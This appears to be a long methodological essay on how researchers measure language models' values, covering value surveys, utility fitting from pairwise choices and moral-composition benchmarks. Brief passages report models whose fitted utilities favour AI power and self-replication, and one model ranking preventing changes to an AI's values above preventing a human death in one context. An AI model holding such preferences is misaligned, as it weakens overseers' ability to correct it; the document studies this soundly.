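Zhang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026) that advanced models share a concentrated "value core". They gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, a worldwide survey of people's views on religion, politics, economics and social life. They asked each question with 625 different backgrounds, which combined five levels each of economic conditions, social norms, danger to the community and social hierarchy, for a total of about 150,000 queries per model.

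They converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values, using a table that assigns each question a weight of +1, −1 or 0 on each value. A model's score on value d is in essence

v_d = Σ_q w_(q,d) · (average answer to question q).

The table always produces ten scores, so the number ten comes from the questionnaire. If the models' answers had varied along only one dimension, the formula would still have returned ten numbers, and if an eleventh value had influenced the answers, its effect would have gone into the ten scores or disappeared. Zhang and colleagues did not set out to count dimensions, so this is not a flaw in their study, but the ten scores are not evidence that chatbots have ten values.

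On the ten scales, most models were further from the most similar country's population than the two most dissimilar countries were from each other. Of 21 representative models, 11 also varied less than the people of any country. This comparison is biased towards finding a tight core, because each model is a single respondent and a country is many. It would be fairer to compare each model with one person who answered under all 625 backgrounds. Even a very tight core could be complex, since models can agree closely on a policy that takes thousands of words to state.

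The core's stability depends on the prompt. Backgrounds about social norms significantly changed eight of the ten scores, and backgrounds about hierarchy changed six. Zhang and colleagues also tried to shift the scores of two small open models, counting a shift only if it was comparable to the differences between national populations. In a check on a second dataset, prompts alone produced such a shift in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and value. Larger models may be harder to shift.

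### Thousands of values or five factors

Huang and colleagues compiled a catalogue of 3,307 values from real conversations, without preset categories or assigned personas. The catalogue seems to contradict both studies, but it mostly records how one model's replies vary from one conversation to the next, because about 91% of the conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For example, Claude expressed "healthy boundaries" unusually often when people asked for relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events.

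The catalogue and the factors can describe the same model because a catalogue counts distinguishable considerations, while factor analysis counts the independent ways in which those considerations rise and fall together. Equity and teamwork are different values, but in the study by Ye and colleagues a subject that scored high on one usually scored high on the other, so both went into the same factor.

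The five top-level groups in Huang and colleagues' catalogue are unrelated to the five factors, because the groups are based on similarity of meaning. Two values can have similar meanings and still vary independently, as patient autonomy and team autonomy might.

Suppose five factors really did lie behind all 3,307 values. The strength of value j in model i would then be

x_ij = μ_j + λ_j1 f_i1 + … + λ_j5 f_i5 + e_ij,

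where μ_j is the average strength of the value across models, the λ's are its five loadings, the f's are the model's five factor scores and e_ij is whatever the factors fail to explain. Once somebody has published the averages and loadings, five numbers are enough to summarize another model. But the published table needs six numbers for each value, or 19,842 in all. Whether the description is short depends on whether the table counts as part of the language or part of the description. (A similar objection applies to the claim that a single direction in a network's activations makes its idea of goodness simple.)

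Rare values are also likely to end up in e_ij. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, so a yes-or-no record of its presence in each conversation has a variance of 0.234 × 0.766, or about 0.18. For a value that appears in 0.04% of conversations, the variance is about 0.0004. Unless the researcher rescales the data first, helpfulness counts as much as about 450 of these rare values, and a rare value will barely affect the results even if it determines the chatbot's answers in the conversations where it appears.

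One weakness of catalogues is that their counts depend on how readily the labeller finds values. The model that labelled Claude's conversations found an average of four values in each. Ye and colleagues checked 512 real chatbot conversations against their list of 123 words and found an average of 47.6 relevant values in each. Their list was far shorter than the one from Claude's conversations, so their higher count probably reflects a looser standard for what counts as relevant.

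### Values that never vary

Principal component analysis begins by subtracting the averages, the μ_j in the formula. This removes anything that all the respondents value equally, so it isn't counted. If a thousand models all weigh forty considerations and differ only in how much they care about harm, the analysis will find one dimension. The count can also be too high. If every model cares about exactly one thing, but different models care about different things, the analysis will find many dimensions even though each model's values are extremely simple.

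Suppose the researcher adds three questions about torture, which every model condemns, to the six-question example. If the answers are identical, they have no variance, and the researcher has to leave them out. If they differ only through random slips, rescaling gives those slips as much weight as real disagreement. In that case, the three questions correlate with nothing and contribute three eigenvalues of 1. The two original dimensions now account for 5.2 of a total variance of 9, or 58%, and the torture questions look like noise.

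A researcher tidying up this questionnaire would probably drop them. Ye and colleagues also removed words that lacked a clear loading, so the thirty or so they discarded could have included a value that all 693 subjects shared.

Adding more models does not solve this if developers train them all to avoid the same things. Researchers would do better to vary the cases and see which changes alter one model's verdicts, as the maze researchers did when they moved walls. Researchers can also study one model at a time by giving it forced choices between outcomes.

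### What people's choices add

Much of the evidence that values have few dimensions comes from the human preferences used to train reward models, which are networks that score a chatbot's responses. Developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, and it usually gives each response a single score. *LoRe* (2025) instead treats each person's preferences as a weighted mix of a few shared scoring functions. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) cites *LoRe* among several studies suggesting that a few hidden factors often account for how people's preferences vary.

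In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such factors in 550,000 pairs of responses, some labelled by people and some by a GPT model. For each pair, they subtracted the network's activations on the rejected response from those on the chosen one, then found the principal components of these differences. There are as many components as activations, which meant 2,048 in their smaller reward model. The first component alone predicted 73.5% of the choices on a standard benchmark, about the same as an ordinary reward model. Others did better on particular qualities, including one that predicted 96% of the judgments about humour, compared with 69% for the ordinary model.

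Luo and colleagues then used five example choices to set weights on 100 components for each of five qualities, including humour and scientific rigour. Average accuracy in the smaller model rose from 71.4% to 90.0%. But 100 random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 84.8%, so most of the gain came from having many directions to weight. Accuracy stopped improving beyond about 100 components. Two texts can differ in length, topic and tone as well as in values, and Luo and colleagues did not examine what each component meant, so this result does not show that people have 100 values.

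Their method also assumes that the average difference between chosen and rejected responses is zero, which they suggest ensuring by normalization. But a preference that everyone shares would show up in that average, so normalization can easily remove it from the count. It need not erase shared preferences entirely, since the first component still predicted choices well.

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) gave each person u a set of weights w_u = w̄ + δ_u, where w̄ is the same for everybody and δ_u is that person's deviation. They fitted the weights to two datasets of real choices, one with 1,029 people and one with 200. In the smaller dataset, which had far more choices per person, setting every deviation to zero changed accuracy on new choices by less than 0.1 percentage points. In both datasets, the weights of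 another person picked at random predicted someone's choices about as well as their own weights did.

The method can detect individual differences when they exist. With invented people whose preferences the team had planted, a person's own weights outperformed somebody else's by 40 percentage points. With real people, the method found no dimensions along which they reliably differ. They may still differ in weaker ways or in ways that the network's activations do not capture, particularly since the model predicted only about 67% of the choices in the smaller dataset. A count of differences also leaves out the values these people share, even though the shared weights improved predictions by three percentage points over the reward model that the team started from.

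Eldagla and colleagues also weaken the case for a few hidden factors. They report that a bug affected the accuracies published for *LoRe*. When they ran *LoRe* on the smaller dataset, it correctly predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of new ones, so most of the individual differences it found were noise.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the large gains that Luo and colleagues obtained from five examples, because their examples came from a benchmark's categories, such as humour, each of which applies one standard consistently. Responses can differ in how funny they are even when people weigh humour against everything else in much the same way.

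### The elbow test

Some writers on AI alignment expect human values to have few dimensions because the brain systems that shape them have limited capacity. On this view, people's values are inconsistent because they are compressed, and an AI could learn them from relatively few examples. Critics reply that a simple reward signal can produce complicated values, because what a brain or network learns also depends on its experience.

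The argument leads to a test in which a researcher uses N of a person's choices between pairs of options to predict the rest. If the person's values have k dimensions, accuracy should stop improving when N is between k log k and k². For ten dimensions, the proposed value of N is about 150.

With k = 10, k log k is about 23 (using natural logarithms) and k² is 100, so neither formula gives 150. Both describe only how N grows with k and leave out a constant multiplier, so N could be 150, but it could also be 30 or 1,000. Without the multiplier, we can't calculate k from an elbow. The curve may also have no sharp elbow. In the simplest case, where a fixed weighting of k known features decides every choice, the error rate is roughly proportional to k/N, so doubling the number of choices roughly halves it, and the curve flattens gradually.

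The claim that simple values need far fewer examples rests on a theorem by Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a learner that watches an expert, such as a driver, whose reward is a weighted sum of k known features. The learner comes within ε of the expert's total reward, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

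m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] · log(2k/δ).

Here γ is a discount factor like the mouse's, and ε(1 − γ) is the tolerated shortfall as a share of the largest possible reward. Proponents of the bottleneck argument calculate that values with 1,000 dimensions would need at least 20 billion demonstrations, and values with ten dimensions about 200 times fewer. The formula gives roughly these figures if the tolerated shortfall is 0.1% and the chance of failure is 10%, but other assumptions change the figures greatly.

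| Features (k) | Shortfall of 0.1% | Shortfall of 10% | Shortfall of 0.1%, tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 106 million | 10,600 | 10.6 million |
| 1,000 | 19.8 billion | 2 million | 19.8 million |

The theorem states how many demonstrations are enough, so 20 billion is not a minimum. The last column shows how much lower the number can go. Abbeel and Ng's argument controls the combined error across all k features, which forces the error on each feature to shrink as k grows. But they also assume that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, so the error in total reward cannot exceed the largest error on any one feature. Controlling only that largest error removes the k in front of the formula. The learner then has to choose its behaviour by the same standard, and Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* gives an alternative algorithm for this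 setting. With the tighter bound, going from ten features to 1,000 less than doubles the number of demonstrations, and the 200-fold advantage of simple values disappears.

The theorem's k is the number of features somebody listed in advance, whether or not they matter to the expert, so it does not measure the dimensions of a person's values. In one experiment, Abbeel and Ng gave the learner 64 features, of which only about six typically affected the reward. They also note that the learner may match the expert's performance without recovering the expert's reward. The theorem is about whole demonstrations, so it does not predict where an elbow in pairwise choices should fall.

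Existing results suggest the test would be misleading. When Luo and colleagues varied the number of example choices, accuracy on one benchmark levelled off after about 15. Taken literally, the two formulas would then imply between four and eight dimensions, but accuracy had kept improving until the team used about 100 components. Fifteen choices were probably enough because the network had already learned from hundreds of thousands of other choices. Eldagla and colleagues gave their model between 5 and 50 choices from each new person, and accuracy never rose above what the shared weights achieved without any examples.

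## Fitting one utility function to a model's choices

Researchers can study a single model's preferences by asking it to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then looking for one scale that explains its choices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) did this with 18 open and 5 proprietary language models and concluded that coherent value systems had emerged in them. Most of its evidence concerns coherence, but some bears on whether the values are simple.

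### From choices to a scale

The team wrote 500 short outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. For each question, they showed a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only a one-letter answer. They asked most questions ten times and swapped the order of the options, so they could estimate how often the model preferred one outcome to the other. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them. A program picked pairs of outcomes that seemed close in utility and had appeared in few questions so far.

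They then fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) traces this kind of model to the law of comparative judgment, which Thurstone published in 1927. It assumes that an outcome's utility varies a little each time the model considers it, following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model chooses whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it prefers x to y is then

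P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

The numerator is the gap between the two average utilities. The denominator is the standard deviation of that gap, which combines the variability of both outcomes. Φ converts the ratio into a probability, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below it. If both standard deviations are 1, a gap of 1 gives a 76% chance of choosing x and a gap of 2 gives 92%. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ that make the observed answers most likely.

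Brown and Young's formula for their maze agents is similar to the Thurstonian model but uses a logistic curve instead of the bell curve. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simpler version of the Thurstonian model that fixes every σ at 1, so 500 concepts need 500 numbers instead of 1,000. It fits these numbers to 12,500 comparisons, about a tenth of all possible pairs.

### How coherent the choices are

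Mazeika and colleagues checked for cycles by sampling sets of three outcomes. If a model decided every pair by tossing a coin, a quarter of these sets would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. In the largest models, the share was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models.

Newer models give similar results. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven recent models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. They fitted separate utilities for saving people of different religions, saving people of different countries, saving animals, and adopting political policies. Across the 28 fits, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and 88.9% in the worst case, compared with 50% for guessing.

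Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict each outcome's utility from a model's activations. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Probes could do this whether or not the network computes one shared scale. If it represented forty considerations along forty directions and never added them up, a weighted sum of those directions would still be a direction, and a probe could find it. The team did not steer along the directions they found, so they did not establish that the network uses them to choose.

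Finally, they tested whether the utilities predict answers to open questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is evidence that the fitted utilities reflect more than a habit of answering A or B, although the choices were still hypothetical.

### A consistent ranking can take thousands of bits

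Two models can both score perfectly on every test of coherence even if one's preferences take far more bits to describe than the other's. Suppose one model always prefers whichever of the 500 outcomes comes earlier in a randomly shuffled list. Its preferences contain no cycles, and a utility function fits them perfectly. But there are 500! possible orders, so specifying this one takes log₂(500!) bits, or about 3,770. Another model might rank the same outcomes by one known quantity, such as how many people survive. In a language with names for a million quantities, it takes 20 bits to pick one and one more to specify whether more is better. With a few extra bits to settle ties, the whole ranking takes a few dozen.

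Coherence does put an upper limit on complexity. If a model's answers followed no pattern, describing them would take one bit per pair, or 124,750 bits. If the answers form a ranking, the number of bits needed falls by a factor of 33. However, the shuffled list and the ranking by survivors are both below this limit.

A simple rule can also produce incoherent choices. Suppose a model chooses the programme that saves more lives, unless the difference is under ten lives, in which case it chooses the cheaper one. Programme A saves 100 people for $3 million, B saves 94 for $2 million and C saves 88 for $1 million. The model chooses B over A and C over B because they are cheaper, but A over C because A saves twelve more people, so its choices form a cycle.

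If less accuracy is enough, one could sort the shuffled list into ten bands of fifty outcomes and toss a coin for pairs in the same band, which would get 95% of the choices right and take about 1,630 bits. Two bands would get 75% right with about 495 bits. Even a rough description of an arbitrary ranking is therefore long, whereas a ranking that follows a short rule should be predictable from far fewer bits.

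### Curves, exchange rates and political views

The best evidence for simplicity in *Utility Engineering* comes from outcomes that differ only in quantity. Mazeika and colleagues gave GPT-4o choices between saving different numbers of people from different countries, for example, and fitted a curve for each good X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X.

Here N is the quantity, a_X sets how steeply utility rises and b_X is the utility of a single unit. The two numbers a_X and b_X replace a separate utility for every quantity. Under this curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. The curves often fitted very closely, but the team left out goods for which they didn't.

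Zhou and Ackerman's results support the idea that quantity matters in a regular way. Within each religion, species or country, the rank correlation between the fitted utilities and the numbers saved averaged 0.9998, where 1 means identical orders. This alone does not make the full ranking simple, because it also has to order outcomes from different groups. Suppose there are 150 outcomes, with ten numbers of lives for each of 15 countries, and every fitted number takes eight bits.

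| Description of the invented ranking | Bits |
|---|---|
| Any order of the 150 outcomes | 873 |
| More lives always better within a country, but countries interleaved in any way | 546 |
| A separate logarithmic curve for each country | 240 |
| Curves with one shared slope and a different height for each country | 128 |
| Number of lives only | A few dozen |

Which row a model belongs in is an empirical question, and the answer may differ by topic. In Zhou and Ackerman's religion rankings, the top three outcomes for every model involved saving 1,000 people, and the bottom three involved saving one. The number saved had less influence on the animal rankings. Qwen3.6 Plus ranked saving one human above saving sixty of any other species, and saving sixty cockroaches was among its bottom three outcomes.

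The curves also give exchange rates. Setting U_X(N) equal to U_Y(M) and solving for N gives the number of units of X that match M units of Y. If both curves have the same slope a, the ratio N/M is exp((b_Y − b_X)/a) at every quantity; otherwise, it changes with the quantity. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

That ratio depends exponentially on utility, so small shifts in utility change it a lot. In Zhou and Ackerman's data, DeepSeek V3.2's utility rises from −2.57 for saving one Christian to +2.49 for saving 1,000, which implies a slope of about 0.73 if utility grows with the natural logarithm of the number saved. At that slope, moving one group's curve by half a unit, a tenth of the difference between saving one person and saving 1,000, changes its exchange rate with every other group by a factor of about two.

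The distances between utilities can also be interpreted in more than one way. A Thurstonian model places two outcomes far apart if the network chooses between them consistently. A logarithmic curve could therefore mean that the network distinguishes 10 lives from 20 only as reliably as 100 from 200, rather than that it values each additional life less. Either way, the curve is a short description of the network's choices, but it may be a poor guide to how much the network values the outcomes.

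Two other findings shorten the description in a similar way. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and various amounts up to five years later closely followed a hyperbolic curve, which needs only one number for its steepness. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results. If that held exactly, the utilities of the 500 outcomes would determine the utility of every gamble on them.

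The political results are less informative. Mazeika and colleagues measured utilities for 150 US policies in language models and in more than thirty politicians and party averages that Llama 3.3 70B simulated. The largest principal component separated left from right, but that component describes only how the respondents differ. The separation may also partly reflect how Llama represents American politics.

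### Turning utilities into a measure of complexity

The fitted utilities form a table with one entry per outcome. Researchers usually test the table on held-out pairs, but both outcomes in such a pair have already appeared in other questions. A short rule, unlike the table, could predict the utility of a new outcome, so a better test of simplicity is to hold out whole outcomes and predict their utilities from their attributes.

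A researcher could rate every outcome on a list of attributes fixed in advance, such as lives saved, money gained, suffering caused and power given to AI. The list should leave out anything like "overall goodness", because the ratings would hide most of the complexity. The researcher would then fit

μ(o) ≈ w₀ + w₁x₁(o) + … + w_k x_k(o),

where x₁(o) to x_k(o) are the outcome's ratings and the w's are weights. Fitting the formula to 400 outcomes and testing it on choices between the other 100 would give its fidelity. Repeating this for different values of k would give a curve like C(a). Choosing ten attributes from a list of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, and ten weights at eight bits each take another 80. If such a formula reproduced 95% of the choices, it would be about a tenth as long as the ten bands needed for an arbitrary ranking. If accuracy kept rising until the formula had hundreds of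 attributes, or if the weights had to change from one kind of outcome to another, the values would look rich. (Whether the values of several acts simply add up needs a test of its own.)

Mazeika and colleagues did something like this with one attribute at a time. They rated each outcome by how much power it would give an AI and by how much it would help the AI spread copies of itself or similar systems. For some models, the second rating correlated with utility at more than 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 would leave three quarters of the variance in utility unexplained. They were looking for dangerous preferences and did not try to find the smallest set of attributes that would explain the ranking.

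Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, came closer to the full formula. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas in which each action carries labels from a list of 301 values, such as honesty or privacy. To estimate the strength of each value from a model's choices, they borrowed an algorithm that rates individual players from the results of team games. They treated each action as a team and its values as the players, so an action's strength is the sum of the strengths of its values. Nair and Wang did this to compare short answers with long ones, but the same fit could show how accuracy falls as researchers remove values from the list. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses related reasoning to infer from a model's choices how much it is willing to pay.

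Noise in the fitted utilities would make any such measure too high. A reader who reran the *Utility Engineering* code noticed that the fitted utilities sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000. A formula based on the amount of money would fit those utilities imperfectly, even though the model would almost certainly choose the larger sum if asked directly. One of the team replied that asking about every pair often fixes the order. He recalled that utilities fitted to a sample of pairs correlated at 0.90 to 0.97 with utilities fitted to all pairs. Squaring those figures suggests that even a perfect formula could explain only about 81% to 94% of the variance in the sampled utilities. Researchers should compare a formula's fit with that limit before treating the unexplained variance as evidence of complexity.

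### Changing the question

A short formula fitted to one set of questions is of limited use if the model's preferences change when the questions are asked differently. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, reworded them, added typos, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software-engineering tasks. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities remained highly correlated across these variations.

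Rewording that changes the meaning of the options can change the results. The reader who reran the code suspected that the models were judging which piece of news was better, not which group to save. News that somebody has recovered from a disease also implies that somebody had it. He rewrote the options to say who would die as well as who would live, and both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini then showed much weaker preferences between religions and nationalities. The team member answered that they had meant to ask about news, and that the utilities should differ because the new wording described different states of the world. He also reported that letting the models reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to one, and agreed that a model does not have a single utility function. His answer defends the original measurements but gives up the idea that they reveal fixed values for human lives.

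Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested the effect of context more systematically. They had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between every pair from a set of 50 outcomes, either when asked directly or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Yet 60.8% of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one of the ten pairs of contexts, and 21.9% of the individual rank comparisons were significant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive model. In the school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions, but for none of them when asked directly.

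Exchange rates were less stable than ranks. Trhlik and colleagues defined an exchange rate as the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, with "no change" set to zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Some pairs varied far more, but a ratio becomes erratic when its denominator is close to zero, so the median is more reliable.

A full description of these models' preferences would therefore have to include the context. At worst, it would need five tables of 50 utilities, but the rankings are so similar that one table with a list of corrections should be much shorter. The corrections may not describe the model's own preferences, since a model that writes a Reddit post may be guessing what the poster would say. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user expects.

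The lack of a neutral option may matter even more. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the 11 countries from the exchange-rate experiment. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale that forced it to lean one way, but it chose "No preference" for every pair when that was added as a fifth option. They averaged ratings instead of fitting curves, so they did not test the ten-to-one ratio itself. Still, adding the neutral option changes the apparent complexity of the model's values from a ranking of 11 countries, which takes up to 25 bits to specify, to "all lives count equally", which takes only a short sentence.

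Defenders of forced choice can reply that an indifferent model would split its answers evenly and show no preference on either scale. GPT-4o's answers on the four-point scale were uneven, so something skewed them. The model may also have learned to say that all lives are equal whenever the format allows it, which would hide a weak preference. Neither format is clearly right, and describing the model's choices under both requires the ranking and a rule for when to apply it.

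Averaging over the order of the options can also hide a preference. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was option A. It always took the money when the amount was $10,000 and always took the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the model's way of expressing indifference, and they found that averaging the two orders made the utilities predict held-out choices much better. But the model would also pick A in both orders if it slightly preferred the car and had a stronger fixed bias towards A. The average would then be 50–50 despite the preference. Averaging would improve the fit in this case too, because it cancels the bias. To reproduce the model's actual answers, one can add the rule "if the options are close, pick A", which takes only a few bits to describe.

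### From choices to behaviour

The fitted utilities may also be specific to short answers. Nair and Wang asked five small models for 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, with the most important values first, and inferred the models' preferences from the order. These preferences correlated only weakly with those inferred from short choices. Part of the mismatch probably comes from the way preferences were measured, since those inferred from long answers of two different lengths often differed too.

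Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models write better when a good text would bring about an outcome they prefer. They asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its text was judged the best. Other models then compared the texts without knowing what was at stake. Texts written for an outcome the model ranked highly won 51.2% of the time against texts written for one it ranked low, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since the texts they wrote when directly urged to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons.

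When the sponsor's cause was one that models are generally trained to oppose, a model's text won only 40.5% of the time against text written with no cause at stake. An aversion to obviously harmful causes therefore affected the models' work, but the detailed ranking of nationalities, species and policies had no detectable effect. Most of the bits in a table of utilities encode that ranking, so the table could make a model's values look much more complex than the considerations that affect how well it works.

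## Testing whether a model adds up moral acts

A utility fitted to single outcomes doesn't show how a model reaches an overall verdict on a person who has lied once and helped others many times. The shortest general rule is to score each act and add the scores. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Weijia Zhang, Ruiqi Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow this rule, using a benchmark called the Moral Composition Arena.

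A model's judgments can be described much more briefly if it scores a combination of acts by adding the scores of the individual acts. The 229 scores for the acts in the benchmark are then enough. If the model judged every combination separately, a full description would need to give each one its own score, including the 26,106 pairs and nearly two million sets of three that those acts can form.

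### From choices to ratings

Most of the acts came from published studies in moral psychology, and the team added 80 very good or very bad ones. Another language model graded each act as an extreme wrong (−2), a minor wrong (−1), neutral (0), a minor virtue (+1) or an extreme virtue (+2). The acts also have labels for the kinds of moral concern in Moral Foundations Theory used here: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The models being tested saw only the text of the acts.

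Ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, first chose the morally better of two people, each described by one act. They then did the same with profiles, which are people described by two acts. The profiles use only 20 of the acts, one for each foundation at each level except neutral. These acts form 190 pairs, and excluding the 30 within a single foundation leaves 160 profiles. Each model made about 1,713 choices between acts and 1,200 between profiles, few enough to repeat the test on almost any chatbot. The ten models made 29,134 choices in total.

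The team turned the choices into ratings with the Elo system, which was developed for chess players. Every act starts at 1000. When act i, rated R_i, meets act j, rated R_j, the expected chance that i wins is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)).

After the choice, the rating of i becomes R_i + 32(S − p), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An act rated 200 points above its opponent should win 76% of the time, so it gains 8 points for a win and loses 24 for a loss. Profiles are rated the same way. The curve has the same shape as the one Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents, but Elo processes the choices one at a time, and each act or profile appeared in only about 15 comparisons. The ratings are therefore noisy, and the rating of an act that always wins may still be rising when the comparisons end.

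### How well the sum predicts

For each model, Zhang and colleagues fitted a straight line,

E_comp = β[E_act(a₁) + E_act(a₂)] + α + ε,

where E_comp is the profile's rating, the two E_act terms are the ratings of its acts, β is the slope, α is a constant and ε is the residual, the part the line fails to explain. On average, the sum explained 73% of the variance in the profiles' ratings. That is not the same as 73% fidelity, which would be the share of choices predicted correctly. If the ratings follow bell curves, the sum should put about 83% of pairs of profiles in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

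The slope was below 1 in all ten models and averaged 0.862, so a difference of 100 points between two sums became about 86 points between the profiles. This could mean that the models discount what they add, but the rating procedure might also shrink the differences. To find out, the team built a synthetic judge for each model that took the model's act ratings as the true scores, added them exactly and always chose the higher total. Each judge's true slope was therefore 1. When the team ran the judges' choices through the same procedure, the average slope was 0.973.

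| Model | Variance explained | Slope | Synthetic judge's slope | Corrected slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 0.808 | 0.891 | 0.917 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 0.899 | 0.986 | 0.913 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 56% | 0.841 | 1.049 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 80% | 0.888 | 0.967 | 0.922 |
| Average of all ten | 73% | 0.862 | 0.973 | 0.889 |

The procedure accounts for only about a fifth of the shortfall on average, but it distorts comparisons between models. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest raw slope of the ten models but the fourth-highest corrected slope.

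Unlike real models, however, the synthetic judge is always consistent. If a model answers less consistently when it has to weigh two acts per person, its profile ratings will bunch together and the slope will fall, even if the model adds. Zhang and colleagues therefore interpret the corrected slopes as compression on the Elo scale, not as the weights a model uses. They report the synthetic judges' slope but not the share of variance explained, so it is unclear how much of the unexplained 27% is noise from having so few comparisons.

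### The premium on extreme acts

A high share of explained variance is weak evidence that a model adds. In *The Devil Rides Again*, Birnbaum (1973) constructed ratings with an exact additive rule in which each doubling of either of two cues raised the rating by one point. A straight-line formula in the raw cues explained only 87% of the variance, while a multiplicative formula explained over 99%. He advised looking at where a rule's predictions fail instead of how well they fit overall.

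Zhang and colleagues tested whether models add up moral acts by comparing two groups of profiles whose ratings had nearly equal sums. Profiles in the first group paired an extreme virtue with a minor wrong, such as pulling a stranger and a baby from a burning car but also having drinks with a colleague during working hours. Profiles in the second paired two minor virtues, such as giving a homeless person a spare sandwich and reminding a server about an unpaid bill. The sums averaged 2119.0 and 2120.1, so a model that added the ratings should have rated the groups about the same. Instead, the first group was rated higher in all ten models, by an average of 35 points. This difference is small, since a 35-point lead under the Elo formula means winning about 55% of the time.

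The premium persisted in several checks. When the team compared only profiles whose sums were within 20 points of each other, it was 40 points. Some extreme acts had won or lost every comparison, so their ratings may have understated how extreme they were, but dropping them raised the premium to 43. Regrouping the profiles by three human annotators' grades gave a premium of 37. An older and much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed a premium of 38.

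All of these figures depend on the same few acts. The profiles include only five minor virtues, which range from reading posts honoring veterans to volunteering in isolation wards during a deadly epidemic. The published margin of error, 24.5 to 43.0 points, accounts for noise in the models' choices but not for the selection of acts. Testing one model on ten different sets of acts would give stronger evidence than finding that ten models agree about these acts.

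### One extra term or many

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models do not add. But a judge that adds perfectly could show the same premium. For example, it might score a minor virtue at 2, a minor wrong at −2 and an extreme virtue at 10. It would then prefer the extreme virtue with the minor wrong (total 8) to two minor virtues (total 4). If it scored the extreme virtue at 5, it would prefer the two minor virtues, by 4 to 3. Its choices between single acts would be identical in both cases, because an extreme virtue still beats a minor one. For a judge this consistent, choices between single acts show only how it ranks the acts, not how far apart it scores them, so the ratings can easily put extreme acts too close to the rest.

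The synthetic judge could not detect this problem because it took the ratings as the true scores. The team also replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, which left the premium at 35 points, but the curve bends the sum, not each act's score. Stretching the scale at both ends, so that extreme acts count for more, might remove the premium, though it would require one extra number. It would also fit a result from the other end of the scale, where two minor wrongs ranked above an extreme wrong with a minor virtue, although the sums there were less closely matched.

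A stricter test is whether replacing one act in a pair always changes the verdict by the same amount, whatever the other act is. Every additive rule implies this, whatever scores it gives the acts. Birnbaum (1972), in *Morality Judgments*, ran this test on students, who rated how wrong it would be to do both of two things, such as pocketing a waitress's tip and poisoning a neighbour's dog. Adding or averaging the separate ratings predicted their judgments with correlations of 0.94 and 0.95 in two experiments, but the additive rule failed the test. When one act was serious, making the other milder lowered the wrongness rating by less. Birnbaum then added a term based on the gap between the two acts relative to their average, which accounted for more than half of the remaining variance.

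The Moral Composition Arena contains the data for such a test, because it crosses the four acts from each foundation with the four from every other. An exploratory table in the paper lists exchange rates, which are the number of steps of intensity in one foundation that have the same effect as one step in another. Under any additive rule, the rate between two foundations must equal the product of the rates through a third. One step of care is worth 0.64 steps of loyalty, and one step of loyalty is worth 0.86 steps of authority, so one step of care should be worth 0.55 steps of authority, which matches the table. But the rates from fairness to loyalty (0.73) and from loyalty to sanctity (0.87) imply a rate of 0.64 from fairness to sanctity, and the table lists 1.07. This mismatch suggests that an act's weight depends partly on the act it is paired with, though each rate comes from only 16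 profiles and noise could produce such gaps.

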